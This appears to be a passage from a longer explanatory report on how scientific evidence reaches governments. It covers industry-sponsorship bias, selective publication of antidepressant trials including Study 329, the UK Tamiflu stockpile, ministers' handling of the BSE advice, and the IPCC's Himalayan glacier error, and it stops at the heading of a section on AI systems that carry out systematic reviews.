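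Suppose that an official thinks a chemical is equally likely to be safe or harmful. An independent reviewer would call it safe 90% of the time if it is safe, and 20% of the time if it is harmful. If that reviewer calls it safe, the probability that it really is safe becomes:

0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.20) ≈ 82%

The manufacturer's staff would call it safe 95% of the time if it is safe, but also 80% of the time if it is harmful. When they call it safe, the probability is:

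0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%

The staff's review should hardly change the official's mind, even if the staff are right and every sentence they write is true. If outside scientists sign it, the official will be 82% confident when the evidence justifies only 54%. An official who can check the original studies can correct for this, so ghostwriting matters less to a pesticide regulator than to someone writing a leaflet for forestry workers.

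How far to discount a sponsored finding depends on how strongly sponsorship is associated with favourable conclusions. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined evidence from 75 papers that had compared company-funded studies of medicines and medical devices with other studies. Company-funded studies were 27% more likely to have favourable results on whether a treatment worked, and 34% more likely to have favourable conclusions. If half of the other studies had favourable conclusions, 67% of the company-funded ones would. That gap is much smaller than the one in the passive-smoking reviews, so the tobacco result should not be generalised to all industries.

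Some of the gap may arise because companies fund trials of drugs they already expect to work. But Lundh and colleagues also found that the conclusions of company-funded studies matched their results less often, which better drugs would not easily explain. Standard checks for bias did not account for the gap either. They mostly examine how researchers ran a trial, such as whether they assigned patients to treatments at random. A sponsor can also influence the evidence before the trial, by choosing a question that suits its product, or afterwards, by leaving unfavourable results unpublished, as happened with antidepressants and Tamiflu.

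Most of these comparisons were between individual studies. *The Influence of Industry Funding and Other Financial Conflicts of Interest*, by Hansen, Lundh and colleagues, looked at systematic reviews and found that they too reached favourable conclusions more often when their authors had financial conflicts.

### Disclosure and stricter rules

The most common safeguard is disclosure. Most medical journals now require authors to declare their funding, their other interests and the sponsor's role in the work, but journals often fail to enforce the last requirement, according to TranspariMED (2017). Disclosure also helps only if readers act on it. Lisa Bero, who worked on both the passive-smoking study and the Cochrane review, argued in Medical Xpress (2012) that anyone who reports a sponsored study's results elsewhere must take the sponsorship into account.

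Experiments suggest that people find it difficult to discount advice from interested parties. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), asked volunteers to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, their average suggestion rose from about $20 to about $24, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers did not discount the advice enough to make up for the increase.

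Professional readers may ignore a declaration of interest. In a trial at a medical journal, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) gave some peer reviewers the authors' full declarations and withheld them from others. The two groups rated the manuscripts almost identically. Neither experiment involved officials reading a policy brief, but together they give little reason to expect that disclosure alone would reduce bias. Disclosure more clearly helps researchers such as Barnes and Bero measure the bias afterwards. Whether a similar label would help when an AI system writes the summary is a separate question.

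Some organisations go further and exclude interested parties. Cochrane does not let companies pay for reviews of their own products, and since 2020 it has required at least two thirds of a review's authors to be free of relevant financial conflicts. The journal that published the glyphosate review now refuses papers supported by tobacco companies. One analysis had found that 96% of the journal's papers on tobacco or nicotine between January 2013 and June 2015 had authors with ties to the industry, and that none reached a negative conclusion. The ban does not cover pesticide manufacturers. A wider ban would have a drawback, because companies fund and own much of the safety data and employ many of the people who understand it.

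Authorship rules are meant to stop ghostwriting by making the people who did the work put their names to it. Many journals now also ask who drafted the text. Christopher Borgert, who organised the 66 researchers, said in Undark's *Christopher Borgert on an Infamous Glyphosate Paper* (2026) that these standards have become much more specific since 2000. He conceded that if Monsanto's staff had written the review and the outside scientists had only signed it, the staff should probably have been authors. The group's own editorial discloses that AI helped to assemble the authors' summaries into a first draft.

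Readers can still learn little from an author list about who chose the question or decided which studies to publish. In *Publication Ethics and the Ghost Management of Medical Publication*, Sismondo and Doucet call this wider control "ghost management" and argue that drug companies practise it at several stages of research and publication.

Editors also depend on authors to tell the truth about who did what. In the glyphosate case, the emails came out only because people with cancer sued and a court process forced Monsanto to hand over its files. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court blocked thousands of similar lawsuits (Whitehurst and Lieb, 2026, *Supreme Court ruling blocks thousands of lawsuits against maker of Roundup weedkiller*), so such evidence may be harder to obtain in future.

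## Antidepressants and Tamiflu: reviews with trials missing

Even an independent reviewer can reach the wrong answer if the studies that would have changed it are missing from the journals. Readers rarely notice, because they would need a list of every study, published or not. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps such a list for new medicines. A company that wants to sell a drug must register every trial it intends to use in its application, state in advance how it will analyse the results, and give the FDA the raw data afterwards.

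### The 74 antidepressant trials

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the journal articles available to doctors. The researchers included all 74 placebo-controlled trials of short-term treatment at the approved doses, with 12,564 patients in total, and noted whether the FDA had judged each result positive. They then looked for an article that matched each trial's drug, doses, number of patients, length and lead investigator. If they found none through databases and reference lists, they asked the manufacturer, eventually by certified letter with a deadline, before counting the trial as unpublished.

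| FDA's judgement of the trial | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Someone who read all 51 articles would have counted 48 positive trials, or 94%. In the FDA's files, 38 of 74 trials were positive, or 51%.

The missing trials also made the drugs look more effective. Turner and colleagues measured effect size as the difference between the average results on the drug and on placebo, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients' results vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The average effect size was 0.41 in the journal articles and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so the published figure was about a third too high. Published effect sizes were inflated for all 12 drugs, by 11% to 69%.

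When Turner and colleagues used the FDA's figures for the published trials only, they got an effect size of 0.37. Roughly 0.06 of the inflation therefore came from leaving out unpublished trials, and 0.04 from how authors wrote up the published ones.

All 12 drugs still did better than placebo, so a health ministry relying on the journals would have been right to conclude that they work, but misled about whether the benefit justified the price or the side effects. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held trials back or journals had rejected them. They also probably counted as unpublished a few trials that had appeared only in articles covering several trials. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a narrative review, lists examples from 40 medical conditions, so the problem is not limited to antidepressants.

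### How a negative trial became a positive article

The 11 negative or questionable trials that looked positive in print are examples of selective outcome reporting. Researchers usually measure many outcomes in a trial, and they can publish or emphasise the ones that came out well. Nine of the 11 articles omitted the result for the original main outcome, and the other two gave more prominence to a better result.

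In 1994, for example, SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, began testing its antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) on adolescents with depression in a trial known as Study 329. Doctors gave each of 275 patients paroxetine, an older drug or a placebo for eight weeks. A 2001 article reported that paroxetine was safe and effective for this age group.

*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial according to its original plan, which named two main outcomes and six secondary ones. One main outcome was the change in a depression score that runs from 0 to 52. The score fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, a gap of 1.6 points, although the plan had set 4 points as the smallest difference that would matter to patients. Neither paroxetine nor the other drug in the trial was significantly better than placebo on any planned outcome. The 2001 article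 reported four significant results, all for outcomes that were not in the plan. According to GSK's internal report on the trial, these outcomes were chosen about two months before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for documents to confirm this and did not get them.

The order of events matters because a long list of outcomes will usually produce a few lucky results. The internal report covered 28 measures. If a drug does nothing and the measures are independent, the chance that at least one of them will be significant at the usual 5% level is:

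1 − 0.95²⁸ ≈ 76%

Measures of depression overlap, so the real chance was lower, but it was still far above 5%.

The article also understated the harms. The company's coding system had an entry called "emotional lability" that could cover suicidal thoughts and acts. When Le Noury and colleagues recoded the doctors' original descriptions, they found more suicidal thoughts and behaviour among patients on paroxetine.

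The figures in the company's internal report agreed with the reanalysis on whether the drug worked. Anyone with that report could have seen that the trial had failed, while a careful reviewer with only the article would have recorded a success. Le Noury and colleagues acknowledge that some of them first came together because they doubted the article, and they made the data available for others to check. GSK told them that the article reflected the "honestly-held views" of its authors and was not misleading.

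In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included promoting Paxil for adolescents, for whom the FDA had never approved it. The Study 329 article carried no warning until September 2025, when the journal attached an expression of concern (Retraction Watch, *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher*, 2025). By then other papers had cited it 451 times. A judge has since dismissed a critic's lawsuit seeking to force a retraction (Retraction Watch, *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*).

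Readers who rely on abstracts, the short summaries at the top of articles, are even worse off. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* followed 105 antidepressant trials, including the 74 that Turner and colleagues had studied. The FDA judged 52 of them negative or questionable. Only 25 of those 52 were published in journals, ten of them as positive results. Another five had abstracts that presented the treatment as effective, so a reader of abstracts could have recognised only ten of the 52 as failures.

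### How Britain came to stockpile Tamiflu

Tamiflu is the Swiss company Roche's brand of oseltamivir, a drug for influenza. Reviewers broadly agree that it shortens the illness a little if patients take it early. A government preparing for a pandemic cares more about whether the drug prevents hospital admissions and deaths.

The main evidence that Tamiflu (oseltamivir) could reduce complications such as pneumonia was a 2003 paper, *Impact of oseltamivir treatment on influenza-related lower respiratory tract complications and hospitalizations*, which pooled ten placebo-controlled trials with 3,564 people. It found that the odds of such complications were about two thirds lower with Tamiflu. Four of its authors worked for Roche. Cochrane's reviewers repeated the result in their own review of flu drugs.

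The BMJ article *Complications* recounts how a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, wrote to Cochrane in 2009 to point out that this conclusion did not come from the reviewers' own analysis. The Cochrane team had relied in good faith on a peer-reviewed paper, as reviewers do every day. Researchers had published only two of the ten sets of trial data, so nobody outside the company could check the other eight.

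The team tried to get the missing data for their next update, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults*. They did not get enough to check the eight trials and withdrew their support for the claim about complications. Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012), in *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, describe how they kept asking Roche for its full trial reports and did not get them.

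By then Britain had bought most of its stockpile. The National Audit Office's *Access to clinical trial information and the stockpiling of Tamiflu* (2013) reports that in 2006 the Department of Health bought enough for a quarter of the population, following World Health Organization guidance that antivirals could reduce complications, hospital admissions and possibly deaths. Two years later the department made a business case for covering 80%. A Cabinet Office paper on the science acknowledged that there was no published evidence that antivirals reduced deaths, and very little that they reduced complications or admissions.

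The government's pandemic advisers had told officials to assume that antivirals would cut both hospital admissions and deaths by 40 to 50%, a figure they inferred partly from unpublished evidence. Officials put this figure into a model, which the business case used to estimate that a package of measures including the drugs would bring a net benefit of about £32 billion a year in the worst case. The Cabinet Office had plainly stated the gap in the evidence, but the calculation in the business case treated the effect as if it had been measured.

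Between 2006–07 and 2012–13 the department spent £424 million on nearly 40 million units of Tamiflu. It spent another £136 million on Relenza, a similar drug made by GSK, in case a flu strain became resistant to Tamiflu. Some of the waste that followed was unrelated to the evidence. The department wrote off 6.5 million units of Tamiflu, worth £74 million, because the health service had kept poor records of how it stored them during the 2009 swine flu pandemic.

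### What the full reports showed

A clinical study report is a document that a company gives regulators about a trial. It describes the trial's plan, conduct and results in far more detail than a journal article does, and companies and regulators had long treated such reports as confidential. In April 2013, Roche promised Cochrane's researchers the reports of all the Tamiflu trials it had sponsored. The promise followed a campaign that began in 2009, according to the British broadcaster Channel 4.

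Jefferson, Jones and colleagues obtained 107 reports from Roche, GSK and the European Medicines Agency for their 2014 review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*. Their analysis of Tamiflu included 20 trials with 9,623 people. In adults, symptoms began to ease 16.8 hours sooner with the drug, after 6.3 days instead of 7. Taken as a precaution, the drug lowered the risk of symptomatic flu by about 3 percentage points. About one adult in 22 vomited because of the treatment.

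Jefferson and colleagues found that Tamiflu had no significant effect on hospital admissions. The share of adults who reported pneumonia was 1 percentage point lower among those on Tamiflu, but nobody had verified these cases, and the effect was not significant in the five trials that used a more detailed form to record the diagnosis. No trial had defined pneumonia in advance. Jefferson and colleagues concluded that the trials could not settle whether the drug prevents complications.

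This does not mean that the advisers' assumption was wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in admissions ran from 0.78 percentage points in one direction to 0.91 in the other. A later analysis put the admission rate without treatment at about 0.6%, and a cut of 45% would then be:

0.45 × 0.6% = 0.27 percentage points

That is well inside the interval. The trials were too small to confirm or rule out such an effect, and the department had based its case on the effect without knowing this.

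### The case for the drug

Several researchers and agencies continued to defend Tamiflu. In 2015, a meta-analysis in The Lancet, *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults*, concluded that it reduced chest complications and hospital admissions. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's summary of the analysis, *Study suggests Tamiflu reduces length of symptoms, complications, and hospital admissions*, reported that illness lasted 98 hours instead of 123 and that the risk of a chest infection needing antibiotics was 44% lower.

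These results differ from Cochrane's partly because the researchers counted different people. The Lancet figures are for patients with laboratory-confirmed flu, and the drug did nothing for patients without it. In the Cochrane review, Jefferson and colleagues analysed everyone who had joined the trials. The Lancet approach is better for judging Tamiflu's effect on influenza, while Cochrane's is closer to ordinary practice, in which doctors often prescribe before they have a test result. At the peak of a pandemic, the gap between the two would narrow because most people with symptoms would have the virus.

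Later evidence has not supported the claim about admissions. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, describes a meta-analysis of 15 trials in about 6,300 outpatients with confirmed flu. Tamiflu did not significantly reduce their rate of hospital admission.

None of these trials establishes what the drug does for patients already in hospital. *ECDC expert opinion on efficacy and effectiveness of neuraminidase inhibitors* (Penttinen and Catchpole, 2016) explains that European countries generally recommended it for hospital patients, while only a minority recommended it for high-risk patients at home. The British health department's review of the 2009 pandemic suggested that Tamiflu might have helped some hospital patients. That review relied on observational studies, in which doctors choose whom to treat, so the treated patients may have differed from the others in ways that affected the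 outcome.

The National Audit Office concluded that a stockpile was probably justified even on cautious assumptions. This is reasonable, because the purchase works like insurance. If a severe pandemic could cost many billions, a drug with a small chance of preventing part of the damage may be worth half a billion. The size of the stockpile is harder to defend. According to the department's own model, covering 50% of the population instead of 25% would bring little extra benefit, as long as the people most at risk received the drug first. The department doubted that those people could be given priority and also wanted to maintain public confidence, so it kept coverage at 50%.

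### Trial registers and access to full reports

Registration is meant to keep a public record of a trial even if nobody publishes it. Researchers register the trial and its main outcomes before they start, so reviewers can later see which trials are unpublished and which outcomes have changed. The US register ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. In 2004, leading medical journals announced that they would require registration before a trial began. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials and required researchers to post basic results.

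Reporting of antidepressant trials has since improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the 2008 comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Among trials that the FDA had not judged positive, the share reported accurately rose from 11% to 47%. Inflation of the effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and was almost zero for the two newest drugs.

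Their list of trials also suggests that registration helped. Of the 30 trials, 22 had a public registration number, and all 22 were published in a journal in some form, although two of them had failed and appeared only in a combined analysis that made them look successful. Of the eight without a number, six were never published, including five of the seven trials of the drug vilazodone. Attitudes and the law were changing in the same years, so registration may not explain all of the improvement.

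Compliance with registration and reporting rules is still uneven. Turner and colleagues reported in 2022 that companies and universities could have owed more than $5 billion in fines for missing US deadlines for posting results, but the government had collected none of it. Many journals that officially require registration still published trials registered late or not at all. The antidepressant figures cover only drugs approved up to 2013, so they cannot show whether reporting has improved since.

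Clinical study reports give reviewers much more complete information than results registers do. Germany's health technology institute checked the documents behind 16 of its drug assessments for 12 items that a reviewer needs, such as how researchers had assigned patients to treatments. The study reports gave complete information on 90% of these items, register entries on 51% and journal articles on 46%, according to *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency*. But the institute had study reports for only 101 of the 268 studies.

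The National Audit Office found that NICE, the body that advises the health service on which medicines are worth their cost, had no legal power to demand trial data. NICE relied on a declaration from the manufacturer's UK medical director, who might not know about trials abroad. NICE could not get the data from the British drug regulator either, because the two had no agreement to share confidential files. According to UK Parliament's *Lack of consensus over how well Tamiflu actually works*, a parliamentary committee recommended in January 2014 that NICE obtain the full methods and results of every trial of the treatments it reviews.

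Data on individual patients would allow the closest check, but checking them takes a lot of work. GSK gave Le Noury and colleagues about 77,000 pages on the patients in Study 329, through a remote system so awkward that in effect only one person could use it. They checked the forms of only 93 of the 275 patients. Many journals now ask for a plan to share such data, but Naudet argued in *Medical journal requirements for clinical trial data sharing* (2021) that these plans do not ensure that anyone shares the data. Publicly funded trials need checking too. In *Restoring STAR\*D* (2025), Xu, Kim and colleagues reanalysed part of a large US government trial of depression treatments because its main publications had departed from the original plan.

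### Why the published articles cannot reveal the gap

Reviewers who have only the published articles can try to detect missing trials with statistics. The best-known method is the funnel plot, a chart of each trial's effect against its size or precision. The results of small trials vary more by chance, so a complete set of results should form a symmetrical funnel. If researchers have left small, disappointing trials unpublished, one side of the funnel's wide end will have fewer points.

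The antidepressant articles passed this test. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* presents funnel plots for the 12 drugs, and none looks lopsided, even though 23 of the 74 trials were missing. This is probably because the missing trials were about as large as the published ones, with a median of 146 patients compared with 153. Other tests exist, but Turner and colleagues knew of none that could reliably detect this kind of bias or rule it out.

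A person or an AI model that accurately summarised all 51 articles would therefore report an effect of 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.45). The FDA's figure, 0.31, is outside that interval. Reading the articles more accurately would only make the wrong number look more reliable. A reviewer could correct it with the FDA's files, but an AI system could do so only if someone gave it access to them.

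## BSE and Himalayan glaciers: errors in scientific advice to governments

Scientific advice can mislead a government even when no company has paid for it and nobody has withheld a study. In 1989 a group of scientists advised British ministers on BSE, a new cattle disease, and ministers repeated their conclusion but left out their warning. In 2007 an international panel published a date by which the Himalayan glaciers might vanish. Almost no evidence supported the date, although experts had reviewed the draft twice.

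### What the Southwood working party concluded

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", destroys the brains of cattle. British vets identified it in 1986 and soon suspected that the cause was feed containing the remains of cattle and sheep. Infected animals look healthy for years. According to a European Environment Agency chapter on the disease, no test in the late 1980s could reliably detect BSE in a live animal before it fell ill, and nobody knew which parts of the body were free of infection. Senior officials realised from the first cases that BSE might endanger people, but could not quantify the risk.

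In April 1988 ministers appointed a working party of four scientists, led by the Oxford zoologist Richard Southwood. None of them specialised in diseases of this kind. They relied heavily on a comparison with scrapie, a similar disease of sheep. People had eaten meat from flocks with scrapie for more than two centuries without any sign of harm, so they reasoned that if BSE was scrapie in a new host, beef was probably safe too.

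The working party reported in February 1989 that the risk to humans appeared remote and that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health. It added that if these judgments were wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious".

A minister needed both statements, because the case for a precaution depends on how bad the harm would be as well as how probable it is. Suppose that "most unlikely" meant a 2% chance, and that 50,000 people would die if the scientists were wrong. The expected number of deaths would be:

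0.02 × 50,000 = 1,000

That would justify a good deal of spending on precautions. A minister who remembered only "most unlikely" might see no reason to spend anything.

### How ministers repeated the conclusion

Ministers' answers in Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament, show how the wording changed. On 16 February, a week after ministers had received the report and before they published it, the junior agriculture minister Donald Thompson told MPs that there was "no evidence that the disease can be transmitted to humans". This was true. But scientists had known of BSE for little more than two years, and human diseases of this type can take decades to appear, so nobody could yet have expected to find such evidence.

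When the government published the report at the end of the month, John MacGregor, the agriculture minister, kept close to its wording. He told MPs that the risk "appears remote" and that effects on human health were therefore "most unlikely", according to Hansard.

In April the MP Ron Davies asked whether the ministry had assessed the danger from cattle that were incubating BSE but had no symptoms. According to Hansard, Thompson replied only that the Southwood report "concludes that it is most unlikely" that BSE will have any implications for human health. He left out the report's warning and did not answer Davies's question. Existing precautions required farmers to send sick cattle for destruction, but infected cattle that looked healthy were still slaughtered for food.

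MacGregor announced a ban on the riskiest offal, such as brain and spinal cord, in June. According to Hansard, he said that the working party "regarded the risk to humans as remote" and called the ban "a matter of extreme prudence". His wording dropped "appears", which made a provisional judgement sound settled. In May 1990 the government's chief medical officer, Donald Acheson, said that everyone could eat British beef safely.

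The ministers left out the report's warning, though they did not misquote it. The report was public, so any MP could have compared it with their answers and found the omission. AI models can also leave out a caveat when they shorten a study.

### What the Phillips inquiry found

In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably infected people, in whom it causes a fatal brain disease called variant CJD. According to the National CJD Research & Surveillance Unit (2025), the disease had killed 178 people in Britain by February 2025, and examination of the brain had confirmed the diagnosis in 123 of them.

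The BSE Inquiry, which the judge Lord Phillips chaired from 1998, published its report in October 2000. Phillips and his two colleagues found that the government had lost sight of Southwood's warning. For years officials and ministers had cited the working party's report, a provisional opinion, as if it were scientific proof that the risk was remote.

The inquiry found that ministers and their officials sincerely believed the risk was remote and were anxious to prevent a panic. It did not accuse ministers of lying. The Independent quoted a passage saying that many could see the potential danger, but "in their heart of hearts they felt that it would never happen". This belief also affected how ministers announced the offal ban, and the inquiry found that they had underplayed its importance for public health. Slaughterhouse staff had less reason to follow the rule strictly if the minister himself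 had called it extreme prudence.

Phillips and his colleagues also criticised scientific advisers. They thought the working party should have looked for practical precautions against infected cattle that seemed healthy. They wrote that an advisory committee should not water down its assessment of a risk for fear of alarming the public, and found that this had happened repeatedly.

The number of deaths partly supports Southwood's assessment. In a population of about 58 million, 178 deaths is roughly three per million, so the risk to any one person was remote, though the offal ban probably helped. But the working party was wrong that BSE was unlikely to have any implications for human health. "Remote" could describe either the risk to one person or the chance that anyone at all would catch the disease, and ministers seldom made clear which they meant.

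After BSE, the government issued guidelines and codes of practice for its advisory committees. Participants in a 2001 discussion with Phillips welcomed them, according to a summary by the Foundation for Science and Technology (2001). A code can make a committee state its doubts clearly, but it has less effect on a minister who later needs a one-sentence answer for Parliament.

### Where the date 2035 came from

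The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations bodies set up in 1988, assesses research on climate change for governments. More than a thousand scientists volunteer to write and review its reports. They work in three groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its effects, and ways to limit it.

The chapter on Asia in the second group's 2007 report put the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner" at "very high" if warming continued at the current rate. The next sentence forecast instead that their area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The chapter cited a 2005 report by the environmental charity WWF.

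WWF had taken the date from a popular magazine. Science 2.0, a science blogging site, traces it to a 1999 magazine story that reported a scientist's speculation. The area figures closely match a 1996 forecast by the Russian glaciologist Vladimir Kotlyakov, but he was writing about all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions, and his date was 2350. Himalayan glaciers cover only about 30,000 square kilometres, roughly a third of the area that the chapter predicted would remain after they shrank.

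Critics outside the IPCC exposed the mistake. In November 2009 the Indian government published a paper by the geologist Vijay Raina that disputed claims of unusually fast melting, and the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". The Canadian glaciologist Graham Cogley then traced the date back through its sources. In a blog post that December, Pielke, a political scientist and frequent critic of the IPCC, contrasted the claim with the panel's assurances that about 2,500 expert reviewers had checked the full assessment (Pielke 2009). The IPCC expressed regret in January 2010.

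Checking one document against the next would have exposed the BSE omission but not the glacier error, because the chapter repeated WWF's date accurately and WWF had repeated the magazine's. Checking that the WWF report existed would also have found nothing wrong, since it was real, unlike the references that AI models sometimes invent. A reviewer had to trace the date back to its origin to discover that it was not based on any study.

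### The comments that reviewers made

In March 2010 the United Nations and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. The glacier passage was the main reason for the request, according to Science News' *Academies recommend that IPCC make changes*. A committee of 12 experts, chaired by the economist Harold Shapiro, had about four months for the work. The IPCC keeps every reviewer's comment and the authors' reply, so the committee could trace how the claim got through the IPCC's review process. It published the exchange in the InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010).

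Six experts commented on the section in the first draft, and none criticised it. On the second draft, the ecologist David Saltz noticed the contradiction between the two forecasts and wrote "You just said it will disappear" beside the figure of 100,000. The authors noted "Missed to clarify this one" and left the text as it was.

Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University doubted that the claim held for the large glaciers of the Karakoram, in the west, and cited research suggesting that some of them were growing. The authors noted that they had been unable to get these papers and would consider them for the final version, but they left the claim in. Reading either of two peer-reviewed articles would at least have made them more cautious.

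An IPCC staff member pointed out that the section had only one reference. The authors replied that they had added more, which satisfied the request but did not strengthen the evidence for the date.

The Indian government came closest to stopping the claim. It called a passage on the glaciers in the draft summary "a very drastic conclusion" that needed a supporting reference or should be deleted. The authors replied that they had removed the boxes of text and cut the material on each region to eight or ten lines. The date did not reach the final summary, so ministers who read only the summary never saw it. But the authors' reply addressed only the length of the text, and nobody checked the evidence or corrected the chapter. The Hindu argued that the case also showed weaknesses in how the Indian government checked IPCC drafts.

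### Review editors and the reforms after 2010

Each IPCC chapter has at least two review editors, who are responsible for making sure that the authors consider each review comment properly and that the text reflects genuine controversies. The chapter's lead authors still have the final say. The InterAcademy Council blamed the glacier error on the authors neglecting thoughtful comments and the review editors letting them do so.

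Part of the explanation is that there were so many comments. The chapter on Asia received 1,553 over two drafts, and the full 2007 assessment about 90,000. The authors had to document a reply to every one, whether it concerned a misplaced comma or a mistaken date. The committee proposed that review editors pick out the most significant issues soon after the comments arrive. Authors would then answer those in detail, reply briefly to other substantive comments, and ignore purely editorial ones. This would save time, but only if the editors recognised which comments mattered. Saltz's remark was a few words long and could easily have passed for an editorial one.

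The committee also noted that the scientists who lead each working group choose its review editors, so the people responsible for a report select those who oversee its review. The IPCC later gave review editors clearer guidance, but working group leaders still choose them.

The committee rejected a ban on unpublished sources. Journal articles made up 84% of the references in the physical science part of the IPCC's 2001 assessment, but only 59% in the part on effects and 36% in the part on limiting climate change. Much useful information on those last two subjects appears in reports by governments, companies and international agencies. The IPCC already required authors to assess such sources critically and label them as not peer-reviewed. The committee found few labels in the 2007 reports, so the problem was mainly that authors had not followed the rule. Scientific American reported that Shapiro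 called for clearer guidelines and stricter enforcement.

The IPCC later barred authors from citing blogs and social media, and advised them that newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources. These rules would probably have stopped an author from citing the 1999 magazine story, but they would not automatically have excluded the WWF report that repeated it.

The committee also called for a conflict-of-interest policy, which the IPCC lacked. In 2011 the panel adopted one, along with a procedure for correcting errors in published reports. The IPCC's leaders, authors and review editors must declare relevant interests, and the panel can exclude anyone whose conflict it cannot resolve. The declarations are confidential, so readers cannot use them to judge a chapter. The policy would not have prevented the glacier error, which came from careless checking. No one has shown that a financial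 interest caused it.

Despite these criticisms, the committee judged the IPCC's process successful overall. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency had already examined the 2007 reports and found that their errors did not affect the main conclusions. A wrong date in one regional chapter has little bearing on whether people are warming the climate, a question other scientists had assessed in a different volume with far more evidence.

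### How governments approve the summary

Few ministers read a thousand-page IPCC report, so the most influential part is the Summary for Policymakers. Scientists draft it, and experts and governments send comments. Government representatives then meet for several days to agree unanimously on the wording, line by line. The scientists who led the work attend and can reject a change that contradicts the full report.

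Supporters argue that governments find it harder to dismiss a text they have approved. Delegates may also spot sentences that a non-scientist would misread. The political aims of the 194 member governments may partly cancel out, because when one country wants a stronger sentence, another will want a weaker one.

Critics told the InterAcademy Council that changes made in the final meeting might be political. Such meetings often end with an all-night session, which favours large delegations and people with stamina. Authors may have to contradict their own government while sitting beside its representative, and some authors are government employees. The committee wanted governments to send their objections in writing before the meeting, and suggested that they could approve the summary section by section instead of line by line.

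The scientists' veto protects the summary against false additions much better than against omissions. If delegates propose a claim that the full report contradicts, the authors can refuse it. If delegates object to a true sentence, the authors may have to drop it to get agreement, and the remaining text will still match the report. This happened in Berlin in 2014, when governments removed figures showing emissions by country income group from a summary, though the figures stayed in the full report. Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped lead a chapter on international cooperation, complained that delegates had opposed text that conflicted with their positions in climate negotiations.

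Selection can also make a summary more alarming. The Dutch agency found that the 2007 summary on the effects of climate change focused more on harm than the underlying report did, and that governments had agreed to this approach. Neither example involves a false statement, so line-by-line approval can keep each sentence accurate while politics influences which sentences ministers see.

### What readers understand by "very likely"

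IPCC authors describe uncertainty in words with fixed definitions, called calibrated uncertainty language. In 2007 they had three scales, and each working group preferred a different one.

| Scale | What it describes | Example | Main user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of understanding | Amount of evidence and agreement among experts | "High agreement, limited evidence" | Group on limiting climate change |
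| Confidence | Chance that a finding is correct | "High confidence": about 8 in 10 | Group on effects |
| Likelihood | Probability of a defined event | "Very likely": above 90% | Group on physical science |

The confidence and likelihood scales can overlap. The InterAcademy Council pointed out that one could have very high confidence that a throw of two dice is extremely unlikely to produce two sixes. It is simpler to call that result extremely unlikely.

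More seriously, authors could attach a strong term to a weak claim. The committee found that the group on effects had expressed high confidence in some statements that had little evidence behind them and in others that were too vague to refute easily. An author can be highly confident that warming "could harm crops in some regions", for example, because almost any future would fit. The glacier passage used similar language, and its "very high" likelihood made a date from a magazine look like a calculated probability.

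The committee recommended that all three groups describe the amount of evidence and agreement. It said they should add probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence, and explain whether each probability came from measurements, models or expert judgement. The IPCC's guidance for its next assessment took a similar approach. Authors now express confidence in words, based on evidence and agreement, and use the likelihood scale only for probabilities they can quantify.

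Even a well-chosen term can mislead, because readers bring their own definitions. The committee cited several studies in which people interpreted the IPCC's terms differently. People who see only the words may underestimate the probability of likely events and overestimate that of unlikely ones. In one of these studies, published in 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked volunteers to read sentences from IPCC reports and estimate the probability each one conveyed. The estimates were closer to 50% than the official definitions, even when the volunteers could look the definitions up. Printing the numbers beside the words brought the estimates closer to the intended probabilities. A later experiment by Budescu's team found the same pattern across 24 countries.

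British officials made the opposite mistake with BSE by treating an unlikely event as impossible. Unlike volunteers in an experiment, they had an industry to protect and a panic to prevent. The Southwood working party had also given them no numerical probability. On the IPCC's scale, "very unlikely" means a probability below 10%, but the working party did not define "most unlikely", so one minister could have taken it to mean one chance in twenty and another one in a million.

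## AI systems that carry out systematic reviews

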